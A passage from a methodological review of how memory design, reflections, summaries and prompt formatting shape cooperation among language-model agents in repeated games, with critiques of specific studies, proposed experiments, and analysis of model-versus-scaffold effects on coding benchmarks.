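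In the main experiment, each agent's prompt also assigned it random scores for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Hishiki and colleagues then removed these scores from the prompt and ran the simulation again.

| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with personality scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
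| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Longer memory reduced cooperation in both versions, but remembering a single encounter lowered it by 64 points when agents had personalities and by 13 when they did not. Agents with personalities but no memory gathered in one large cooperative cluster. When they remembered one encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, isolated defectors drifted around the plane. Without personalities, some clusters survived even at the longest memory. The figures without personalities come from only three runs per setting, compared with ten for the others, but the gap between the two versions at one encounter is very large.

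The effect of memory here depends on another part of the scaffold. A researcher who ran only the first version would report that Gemini turns hostile as soon as it has any memory. The second version suggests that Gemini is fairly cooperative but becomes warier as its record grows.

Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defect first, and that distrust then spreads through memory. That fits the correlations in their runs with a one-encounter memory, where agreeable agents cooperated more (r = 0.55) and neurotic ones less (r = −0.23). But the prompt with personalities also asked agents to explain their decisions in terms of their traits, which might change how the model interprets any record. Giving all 100 agents the same average scores would separate the two explanations, since it keeps the personality text and removes the differences between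 agents.

They also measured the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. A similar decline appeared in the first 30 steps, from +0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer memories more negatively. But many defections can occur in 30 steps, and a sentence that accurately reports one will sound negative regardless of how the agent interprets it.

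An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite pattern for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which seemed to cooperate more as its memory grew. Hishiki and colleagues have withdrawn those results pending validation, so the study currently supports conclusions about one model.

### An amnesia test and its control group

The experiments above fixed each agent's memory design from the first round. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, instead changed the record in the middle of a game. Four models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a script that always defects. After 14 rounds, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control.

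Cooperation fell in every condition when the researchers erased the evidence, although they had expected that erasure might restore it. They concluded that erasure "deepens the collapse", and they attribute this to a habit of retaliation that had formed by round 14 and persisted after the evidence for it was gone.

The control group contradicts this reading. Cooperation fell there too, with no erasure at all. To estimate what a treatment did, a researcher has to subtract the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

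$$\text{effect} = (C^{\,\text{treated}}_{\text{after}} - C^{\,\text{treated}}_{\text{before}}) - (C^{\,\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - C^{\,\text{control}}_{\text{before}})$$

The table gives changes in percentage points. Half of the agents never had game history in their prompts, and the last two columns show their results separately from those of the other half.

| Change to the record | All agents | Effect after subtracting control | Agents with history | Agents without history |
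|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.36 | | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.06 | +0.30 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Only the last three rounds kept | −4.37 | +0.99 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Only the last seven rounds kept | −7.04 | −1.68 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

The effects are tiny. Each condition contains 288 decisions after the cut, so 0.30 percentage points is about one decision and 1.68 is about five. Some effects are positive and others negative, and keeping seven rounds gave a worse result than keeping three, even though it erases less.

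Among the agents that could see their history, cooperation fell the most in the control group. This difference seems to be noise too, although at face value it means that erasing the record softened the decline, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The last column covers the agents without a history, which had no record to erase, so the four conditions should have been identical for them. Their results still differ by more than five points, about as much as the largest apparent effect among the agents with a history.

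The decline comes largely from how Monoli and colleagues averaged the rounds. They report that agents with a history all cooperated in the first round, before they had seen the opponent move, and that cooperation then collapsed almost at once. The first round adds about seven percentage points to the average for the first 14 rounds. Without it, the average before the cut would be about 10%, compared with about 9% afterwards. Cooperation changed very little at round 14 in any condition.

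The choice of opponent made a clear result unlikely. Defecting is the best reply to a player that always defects, so an agent that keeps defecting may not be holding a grudge. Cutting the record to three or seven rounds also changed the evidence little, because every remaining round still showed a defection. Monoli and colleagues acknowledge that these two treatments shortened the record without changing its content.

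The proposed habit could still exist. Half of the agents wrote reflections on the game, and the erasure left these in the prompt, so those agents may have kept reading their own reasons for defecting. Testing this would require an opponent that begins to cooperate at round 14. Agents with intact and erased records would then face the same new behaviour, and the difference in how soon they resumed cooperation would measure the effect of the old record.

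The experiment consists of 48 runs, each with one 20-round game under every treatment, and decisions within a game depend heavily on one another. Monoli and colleagues describe the data as 3,840 match records and argue that so many observations rule out chance, but each record is an individual decision within a game.

### Changing only the format

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed how the prompt presented past events but kept the events the same. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The prompt gave the history as either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate and total points. In a separate test, the researchers varied the format of the agent's persona, a short description of a strategic player who looks for patterns to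 exploit. They wrote the persona as plain sentences, a bulleted list or a table.

The figures below are the largest differences in cooperation between any two formats, in percentage points.

| Model | Format of the memory | Format of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

Of the memory results, only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant. Gemini's difference of 13.8 points was the largest, but its runs evidently varied too much to rule out chance. The lack of significance does not show that there was no effect.

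GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when its persona was written in sentences and 23.0% when it was written as a list. The wording also differed slightly between these two versions, but that can hardly explain the drop, because GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time when the persona was a table with nearly the same phrases as the list. The list and the table lowered Gemini's cooperation equally, so the wording could be responsible for its drop.

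These results don't conflict with the memory curse. Ye and colleagues changed the format of a record that never exceeded nine rounds, while Liu and colleagues changed which events the agent could see. A model might respond strongly to a betrayal whether it appears in a table or a sentence. But the results also show that a part of the prompt that nobody thinks of as a treatment can change cooperation as much as the longest window in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Two memory studies with identical windows but differently formatted personas could easily lead to different conclusions about a model's character.

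The format of the history may matter more when it includes defections, since steady cooperation looks the same in any format. Ye and colleagues also had the models play four scripted opponents, two of which defect some or all of the time. In those games, adding statistics to a history written in sentences changed Claude's cooperation by 11.4 points on average, compared with 2.3 points when it played a copy of itself.

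Persona format, by contrast, often had a larger effect against copies than against scripts. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from sentences to a list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripts and by 75 against a copy. Claude and Gemini also reacted more strongly against copies, while DeepSeek reacted less strongly. Copies respond to each other, so their play can enlarge or shrink a prompt's effect. Liu and colleagues used only copies, and some of their largest declines might be smaller against a fixed opponent.

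Ye and colleagues also tested memory length, but in a simulated social network where 100 agents with fixed opinions chose whose posts to share or answer. Extending the memory window from two rounds to four made agents on three of the four models interact more with those who shared their opinion. The longer window had no significant effect on GPT-5.2 agents, but rewriting their personas from a list into prose made them interact more often with agents who held different opinions.

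## Removing or replacing reflection and summaries

When experimenters change a list of past moves, they know exactly what the agent would otherwise have read. Reflections and summaries are harder to control, because a model writes them and the text differs from run to run. Deleting them is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret.

### What deletion changes

Suppose an agent is about to play round 41 of a prisoner's dilemma. Its prompt contains the last ten rounds, at about 12 words each, and a 60-word summary of the first 30. The partner defected in rounds 4 and 5 and has cooperated ever since, but the summary describes the partner as "unreliable". An experimenter could replace the summary with any of several things.

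| Text about rounds 1–30 | Words of history in the prompt | Evidence of the defections |
|---|---|---|
| The model's summary | 180 | The label "unreliable" |
| Nothing | 120 | None |
| Neutral text of equal length | 180 | None |
| The original 30 rounds | 480 | Both defections and 28 rounds of cooperation |

If the agent cooperates more after the summary is removed, the cause could be the missing label for the partner, the missing evidence or the shorter prompt. Replacing the summary with neutral text keeps the prompt the same length. Replacing it with the original rounds shows whether the label makes the agent treat the partner worse than the full evidence would, though this also makes the prompt much longer. Some scaffolds fill free space with older records, so deleting a summary can bring back the events it replaced.

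A reflection is usually stored alongside the records it is based on, so deleting it may remove a conclusion without removing any facts. But when an agent writes its reflection in the same reply as its move, removing the reflection can also remove the reasoning before the choice, and the agent may simply answer. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by letting GPT-4 continue to write its PLANS and INSIGHTS files, then erasing the files between periods.

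### Four tests

| Test | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the component | The total effect of having it in this scaffold | Mixes the effects of content, length and lost information |
| Replace its output with neutral text of equal length | The effect of the content | Irrelevant text can be distracting |
| Have one fixed model write for every agent | How differently models act on notes from the same writer | Every agent inherits that writer's habits |
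| Transplant one agent's memories into another | How far behaviour follows the memories rather than the model reading them | The memories may not fit the new agent's role or situation |

Replacing a reflection or summary with neutral text is similar to how Liu and colleagues replaced the content of lists of moves. No text is perfectly neutral, so it's worth trying more than one kind, such as a repeat of the rules and a summary of an unrelated game.

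The last two tests separate writing from reading. Let $Y_{wr}$ be the behaviour of an agent when model $w$ wrote its notes and model $r$ reads them. For two models A and B, the average effects of changing the writer and the reader are

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{BA}-Y_{AA})+(Y_{BB}-Y_{AB})\big], \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{AB}-Y_{AA})+(Y_{BB}-Y_{BA})\big]$$

They add up to $Y_{BB}-Y_{AA}$, the difference that a researcher sees when each model uses its own notes.

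In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) ran this kind of swap with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model compressed 48 invented histories into notes, and both models then answered questions from each set of notes. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama wrote** | 37.6% | 33.9% |
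| **Qwen wrote** | 47.5% | 47.2% |

When each model read its own notes, Qwen beat Llama by 9.6 points. By the formula above, the writer effect is +11.6 points and the reader effect is −2.0, so Qwen's whole advantage came from writing better notes. Although the reader effect is negative for notes, Qwen did better when both models read the full histories, getting 91% right to Llama's 71%.

The test measured recall, not cooperation, but the same swap would work in a game. If an unforgiving agent became forgiving after receiving a forgiving agent's notes, then its original notes were causing the unforgiving behavior.

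Goyal and Ray also had the models fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing freely. Switching the writer then changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points for either reader. They had designed the fields around the events in their histories, which is easy for a game with two possible moves but would be harder for a simulated town.

### Reflection in a gossip game

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of reflection in a social dilemma. Nine agents play a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point to give a recipient 5. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor directly. Instead, it publishes a message about what the donor did, in a tone from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent can read the full log of messages. Giving therefore benefits a donor only if later donors reward a good reputation.

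Agents also reflect on how to serve their own interests, and the scaffold stores these reflections in their memory. Zhu and colleagues removed reflection in one condition and gossip in another. The table gives cooperation rates, averaged over five runs of 36 rounds.

| Model | Gossip and reflection | Gossip without reflection | Reflection without gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 0% |
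| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The log of messages stayed in the prompt throughout, so the ablation removed reflection but not memory. The log also holds most of what an agent can know about a new partner, because the two have never met. Zhu and colleagues don't make clear whether the agents without reflection kept the private record of their own earlier rounds.

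Removing reflection lowered average cooperation across the eight models from 86% to 74%. Without reflection, six models cooperated in at least 97% of rounds and two never cooperated, so the average does not describe any of them. A researcher who tested only o4-mini would conclude that reflection is irrelevant, while one who tested only Kimi would conclude that cooperation depends on it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip is the main driver of cooperation and that reflection is helpful but not strictly necessary. That is fair for most of the models, but for Kimi and Qwen, removing either gossip or reflection brought cooperation to zero. In the pricing experiment, by contrast, one notes file could largely replace the other.

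Their explanation is that models with strong reasoning can do without reflection, while weaker ones need it. But they classify Kimi and Qwen as reasoning models, and all four models they classify as chat models cooperated without reflection. GPT-4o mini may cooperate regardless of the incentives. It cooperated 96% of the time even when agents knew which round was last, a condition in which theory predicts that self-interested players defect in every round.

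A cooperation rate of exactly zero also means that the first donor in every run defected, even though that donor had no stored reflections to lose. Perhaps the first donors would have defected anyway, and agents with reflection later recovered from the bad start. Alternatively, the ablation may also have removed reasoning at the moment of choice, since the standard prompt asks the donor to reflect and briefly justify its move. Comparing the opening moves in the two conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

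Chance variation in a few runs could account for the rise in Gemini's cooperation from 60% to 98%. With reflection, the standard error was 22 points, close to the largest possible for five runs that average 60%, so some runs must have been almost fully cooperative and others almost fully uncooperative. Gemini's rate also rose to 91% when Zhu and colleagues kept reflection but removed some advice on game theory from the prompt. The same change lowered Llama's rate from 94% to 58%.

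### Ablations that measured something else

Park and colleagues' 2023 ablation of their simulated town is the best-known test of reflection, but it measured believability rather than cooperation. They interviewed the characters about their memories, plans and opinions, and 100 people ranked the answers from different versions of the architecture. On a rating scale derived from the rankings, the full version scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any access to memory. Answers written by human crowdworkers scored 23.0.

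These results support the claim that reflection makes characters more convincing. They don't show how reflection affects cooperation, because a convincing character can be generous or vindictive.

The design is still useful because all versions answered from the same two days of events. Park and colleagues ran the town once, with the full architecture, and did not restrict what the characters could access until the interview. Cahyono's restarted agents also shared the same history, but those restarts could show how reflection changes what agents do afterwards, which the interviews could not.

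*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* varies the memory mechanism (how an agent stores and retrieves experience) independently of the stored content as agents move from coding problems to mathematics. Transplanting the mechanism had no consistent effect across five memory systems. Agents that could retrieve transplanted content but not add to it did little better than agents with no memory. The weaker of the two models tested gained up to 15 percentage points from transplants, compared with 7 for the stronger.

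All of this concerns task performance, but the same design would suit a study of grudges. After a hostile game, one agent could keep its old reflections but write no new ones, while another could start with no reflections but write new ones. A third agent could do both, and a fourth neither. If only the agents with old reflections mistreated a new, friendly partner, the hostility would come from the stored content. If the agents that started empty were also hostile, their new reflections might be the cause.

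In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a framework in which each agent module has a fixed interface, so researchers can swap one without rewriting the others. They tested agents on household tasks, navigation and a simulated delivery job. In the delivery job, replacing a basic memory with one that also stores summaries and broader insights raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 for agents that alternate reasoning with action. The benefit was weaker and less consistent for agents that reason step by step before acting, so the effect of the memory module depended on the reasoning module.

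The effect of adding notes also depended on how the model was trained. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on the delivery job both with and without a summary of its own progress every eight actions. Adding a running sheet of lessons after training raised profit from 5.83 to 8.27 for the model trained with summaries, but lowered it from 5.62 to 5.02 for the model trained without them. A model's response to summaries in a social dilemma could likewise depend on how similar they are to what it saw in training.

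*AgentSpec* also measured task performance. Its reflection module mostly critiques or revises a decision before the agent acts, whereas the reflections in Park and colleagues' simulated town are stored conclusions. Two papers that both report "removing reflection" can therefore have removed different things.

### The evidence on summaries

A literature search in December 2026 found no cooperation study that isolates the effect of model-written summaries, though the search wasn't exhaustive. Liu and colleagues also note a lack of large, systematic studies of memory in social dilemmas with several agents.

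The nearest test in a repeated game comes from *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), in which agents repeatedly chose routes through a network where busier roads are slower. The study tested every combination of three variations in the history agents received: whether it showed all agents' choices or only the agent's own, whether it gave payoffs or the amount lost by not choosing the best route, and whether it was a full chat or a summary. Agents behaved more as game theory predicts when they received summaries rather than full chats.

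That doesn't necessarily mean they cooperated more. The network is a standard example of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has a selfish reason to use it. With the extra road in place, moving closer to the theoretical prediction would take them further from the group's best outcome.

The summaries were cumulative tables of results, so no model selected what to leave out or labeled anyone selfish. The full chat included the agent's earlier replies, with their reasoning, but the tables did not. The comparison therefore combines the effect of shortening the record with that of removing old reasoning.

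Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, used model-written summaries. Pairs of characters with private social goals, such as persuading the other to donate to charity, met in 40 episodes. When agents received full transcripts of every earlier episode, they became less believable and less successful at reaching their goals across the episodes. With summaries of 200 to 300 words per episode, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of both scales, and Llama 3.1 declined less than it had with full transcripts.

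However, the instructions for these summaries required useful negotiation techniques and facts about the other character, so the summaries contained advice as well as a shorter record. Reaching a private goal is also not the same as cooperating, since an agent can do it by talking its partner into a bad deal. In five harder scenarios that required agents to use their past interactions, goal scores fell sharply even with summaries.

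*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) ran a simulated society with long-term memory and summaries switched off, and no agents died in 52 weeks. According to the paper, judging the effect of memory on behaviour would require a matched comparison with memory switched on.

Agents that do office and programming work often replace a long context with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the agent's goal and progress survived compaction because the agent could reread its files, but that some rules found only in the context disappeared. Cooperation studies could look for similar losses, since a summary in a common-resource game could drop an agreed catch limit.

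The effect also varies between agents. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) grouped data-analysis agents by how they worked. Compaction barely changed the behaviour of agents that investigated thoroughly, but among those that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) adds that an agent's overall success rate can stay the same even when there are large changes in which tasks it solves. Similarly, a summary could make agents kinder to some partners and harsher to others without changing the overall cooperation rate.

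### An experiment to isolate summarization

In a suitable experiment, the researcher could write 100 histories of a 35-round prisoner's dilemma and use the same histories in all seven arms. In each history, the partner would defect one to six times in the first 30 rounds and never in the last five. Every agent would see the last five rounds in full, and the arms would differ only in the text about the first 30.

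| Arm | Text about rounds 1–30 |
|---|---|
| Original record | Every move |
| Own summary | Up to 100 words by the model that will play |
| Padded summary | The same summary, with neutral text added to match the original record's length |
| Another model's summary | Up to 100 words by one fixed model |
| Software summary | Counts and dates of defections, in about 100 words |
| Neutral text | About 100 words unrelated to the partner |
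| Nothing | No text |

The models would rewrite their summaries after rounds 10, 20 and 30, each time using the previous version and the ten new rounds, so that details could drift. From round 36, each agent would play 20 more rounds against a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating. The summary would stay fixed during these rounds, and the new rounds would be kept in full alongside it. Because a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, continued defection is more likely to reflect a grudge than an attempt to exploit the partner.

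The payoffs, instructions, model versions, temperature and format of the recent rounds would stay fixed. Agents wouldn't know when the game ends.

The main outcome would be the cooperation rate over the 20 new rounds. Researchers should report the first new move separately, because the agents have not yet had different experiences since the restart. They should also count how many defections remain in the summaries and how often a label such as "untrustworthy" replaces them.

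Four comparisons would answer most of the question:

- The padded summary against the original record gives the effect of summarizing at equal length.
- The model's own summary against the other model's gives the effect of the writer.
- The model's own summary against the software's gives the effect of its wording and choice of facts.
- Neutral text against nothing gives the effect of length.

The number of histories follows from the size of the effect worth detecting. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two arms on the same history, and $d$ is the smallest difference of interest, the experiment needs about

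$$n = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{0.8})^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

histories for an 80% chance of detecting it. In Liu and colleagues' games, the standard deviation between runs of the same condition was sometimes 15 to 22 points, so 30 points is a reasonable first guess for $\sigma$. To detect a difference of 10 points with four comparisons, each tested at $\alpha = 0.0125$, $n$ is about 100. With seven arms and four models, that makes 2,800 runs of 20 rounds each. A pilot should check the guess about $\sigma$, since doubling it would quadruple the number of histories.

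A restart can't capture every effect of summaries. In a full game, an agent that misremembers its partner's behavior may provoke a real defection, which the next summary records accurately. Measuring this effect would require a second set of runs in which agents use their assigned memory starting in the first round, with the whole game as the unit of analysis.

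## Comparing models with memory held fixed

The tests so far held the model fixed and varied its memory. Studies that rank models instead give every model the same memory and attribute any difference in behaviour to the models. The ranking may change under another memory configuration, so a crossed design runs every model under every configuration.

### A ranking that reverses

Liu and colleagues ran all seven of their models with every history window, so their memory-curse data form a crossed design. Here are four of their cooperation rates from the traveler's dilemma:

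| | One round visible | 80 rounds visible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0% | 35.3% | 67.65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Average | 50.2% | 67.65% | 58.9% |

A researcher who used only the one-round window would call Gemma by far the more cooperative model, and one who used only the 80-round window would say the same of Llama. The usual way to analyse such a table is to split each cell into four parts:

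$$Y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + (\alpha\beta)_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the effect of model $m$, $\beta_s$ the effect of memory setting $s$, and $(\alpha\beta)_{ms}$ the interaction effect. Gemma's average is 8.7 points above the overall average and Llama's is 8.7 below. The 80-round average is also 8.7 points above the overall one, and the one-round average 8.7 below. (The two effects are the same size only because two of the cells happen to be 100%.)

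If these effects simply added up, Gemma would cooperate 58.9 + 8.7 − 8.7 = 58.9% of the time with one round visible. It actually cooperated 100% of the time, so the interaction is +41.1 points in that cell. It has the same size in the other three cells, with a plus sign for Llama at 80 rounds and a minus sign for the other two. The interaction's share of the variation among the four cells is

$$\frac{41.1^2}{8.7^2 + 8.7^2 + 41.1^2} \approx 92\%$$

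The model and the memory setting account for about 4% each. In a two-by-two table, the ranking reverses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect, and here the interaction is almost five times as large. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but Gemma's result at 80 rounds was the only one that varied much between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

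This pair is an extreme example, so it shows that rankings can reverse, not how often they do. The reversal also depends entirely on the one-round window. Llama's cooperation jumped from 0.4% to 99.2% when a second round became visible, and Llama stayed ahead of Gemma at every longer window. If a two-round column replaces the one-round column, the model accounts for 78% of the variation, the memory setting for 10% and the interaction for 11%. These shares depend on which settings the researcher picked, and changing one setting can change them substantially.

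The definition of cooperation exaggerates the contrast too, since only a claim of 5 counts. With one round visible, Llama's agents earned 4.01 points per round on average, so they were mostly claiming 4. In payoffs, weighted towards early rounds, Gemma fell from 5.00 to 2.80 as the window grew from one round to 80, while Llama rose from 4.01 to 4.75. The ranking still reverses, but the interaction's share drops to 74%. (Two agents that always claim 5 earn exactly 5, so Llama's 100% cooperation rate at 80 rounds probably leaves out some early rounds.)

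Across the full table of seven models and eight memory windows, from one round to 80, the model accounts for 63% of the variation in traveler's dilemma results and the window for 8%. The other 29% combines the interaction between model and window with chance differences between runs. Judging by the reported standard deviations, chance makes up perhaps a fifth of that 29%.

The four games allow 84 comparisons between pairs of models. Increasing the number of visible rounds from two to 80 reverses the order in 17 of them, though in five of those the models were within two points of each other at one of the two settings. In one of the clearer reversals, Mistral 7B overtook GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game only because GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation collapsed.

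Some models keep roughly the same rank in a game as the memory window changes. Llama 3.3 70B was first, or within 0.1 points of first, in three of the four games at every window from one round to 80. GPT-OSS-20B was last in the prisoner's dilemma at all of those windows. These stable rankings are more likely to reflect a disposition than a result from a single window, but they are still specific to a game. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time with one round visible and 7% with 80.

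### What "the same memory" means

A researcher who says all the models had the same memory could mean the same code, the same text or the same usable information.

With the same code, every model follows identical rules for storing, retrieving and summarizing, but builds its own record. Emergence World worked this way, and its towns soon had very different pasts. This is the right comparison for a developer choosing a model for an existing scaffold, because the chosen model will have to work with the notes it writes there. The code should limit history by rounds rather than by tokens. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a limit of 2,000 tokens could hold more rounds for one model than for another.

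Identical code can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. When the scaffold handled failed requests, duplicate rows and the final submission, all seven models submitted identical data and got perfect scores. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored perfectly, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1 and two scored zero.

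Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the claim is about. If a game's software labels a partner "untrustworthy" for every agent, the software has already made one of those decisions.

When the memory text is held fixed, every model reads the same record and chooses its next move, as in Rehm's fixed ballots. This is the right way to test whether one model forgives a given betrayal more readily than another, since neither model wrote the record. The control lasts only until the first new move, because the records then start to differ. The shared record may also attribute to the agent moves that its model would never have made, and some models might react oddly to that.

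Two models given the same text can recall different amounts of it. In Goyal and Ray's recall test, for example, Qwen2.5 recalled more from the full histories than Llama 3.1 did. In a game, a model that misses old defections will seem forgiving.

To give models the same usable information, a researcher can ask each one factual questions about the record, such as how often the partner defected and when it last did so. The researcher can then shorten the record, or add counts calculated by software, until every model answers equally well. This method suits claims about models' dispositions rather than their abilities.

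A developer choosing a model would be right to object to tailoring the record to each model, because using a long record well is part of what a model does. If a model forgives because it loses track, it will do the same in deployment, and a record tailored to its weaknesses would hide this. Tailoring also means that the models no longer read the same text.

But a researcher who wants to explain why one model forgives more than another needs to know whether the more forgiving model noticed the defections. A reasonable compromise is to give every model identical text at first and check its recall. If the more forgiving model also recalls less, the researcher can add the same counts to every model's record and run the game again. The difference in forgiveness was probably due to reading if it disappears, and is better evidence of disposition if it remains. However, a model that answers questions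 about a record correctly may still ignore it when choosing a move.

### How much of a coding agent's score comes from its scaffold

The best data on separating models from scaffolds come from coding benchmarks. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and treated the ability of each agent as a sum:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pairing}}$$

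He repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The table shows how much of the variance in ability each part accounts for.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 well-connected runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

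The first row is misleading because the data are sparse. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, a good result could be due to either, and the split depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions. The second row keeps only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That leaves ten of each, so the estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

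Pooling published cooperation studies would have the same problem, because research groups tend to build their own scaffolds and choose their own models. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) raises this problem with earlier studies of how coding agents behave. One compared a scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different scaffold running DeepSeek-V3, so its results can't show whether the scaffold or the model caused any differences.

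Even in the well-connected data, the pairing term mixes real interaction with chance and with differences that the labels don't record, such as scaffold version. It is also sensitive to errors. Bulut found two runs whose result files contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have raised the variance of the pairing term more than fivefold. When two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, their ranking reversed between scaffolds in 2 of 15 comparisons, both times with small gaps.

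These data are observational, since the teams that submit agents choose the model and scaffold together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) includes a small controlled comparison, in which three models each attempted 642 coding tasks in the same three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved the three models' scores by 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Splitting the variation in the nine scores in the same way as for the cooperation rates above attributes 80% to the model, 9% to the scaffold and 11% to the interaction. That is close to Bulut's estimate, although two of the models scored above 95% in every scaffold, which left their scores little room to vary.

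A small average share can still include large individual effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds, while the top thirty entries were only 8.8 points apart, so the scaffold can easily decide the order of close competitors.

The results from τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help a simulated user, give even less reason to attribute scores to the model. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in a scaffold that prompts only for actions and came last in one that prompts for reasoning before each action.

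The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. Differences between tasks explained most of the rest. However, Zhang and colleagues ran each task only once per combination of scaffold and model, and they say that chance variation was about as large as the differences they found. The scaffold swaps are therefore a reason to test more than one scaffold, but only weak evidence about which factor matters more.

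### Why these shares may not apply to cooperation

The share of variance attributed to the model depends on how different the models are. The runs in Bulut's SWE-bench data date from 2023 to 2026 and solve between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks. This wide range of ability makes the model's share large. A cooperation study that compares the latest models from a few leading companies might attribute much less variation to them.

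Memory also works differently in coding tasks and games. A coding agent that forgets what it read can usually reopen the file, and it can run tests to find its mistakes, but an agent in a game can't look up a defection that its scaffold has dropped. In a game, small early differences can also grow as the opponent reacts to them.

A scaffold includes more than memory, and the memory part itself varies. Rombaut found seven strategies for shortening the context among 13 coding scaffolds. The 14% in Bulut's well-connected data is therefore not an estimate for memory alone. In a simple game, however, memory can be most of the scaffold.

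The memory-curse data are consistent with this caution. In the traveler's dilemma, the interaction's share is 29%, several times the 4% to 5% that Bulut found for the pairing, even after allowing for chance. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 29% comes from one game in which only the history window varied, and it is based on raw percentages, whereas Bulut used a statistical scale of ability.

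### What CoopEval holds fixed

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, built what may be the most careful comparison of models in social dilemmas so far. They tested six systems in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and kept these conditions the same for all of them:

- Agents saw the last three rounds and knew that another round would follow with a probability of 80%.
- The prompts shared one format, used neutral labels for the moves and told every agent to maximize its own points.
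- Agents gave a probability for each move, and the software drew the actual move.
- The temperature was 1, and each combination of systems ran three times.

In games with a fixed partner, they also paired every system with every other one. This is better than pairing each system with a copy of itself, where changing the model also changes the opponent.

*CoopEval* did not hold reasoning fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash was tested twice, once at medium effort and once with instructions to answer without explanation. The other five systems got a prompt to think step by step. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning changed how models used long histories, so some of the differences between systems may come from these settings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* deals with this by reporting each result for a combination of model, scaffold and effort setting.

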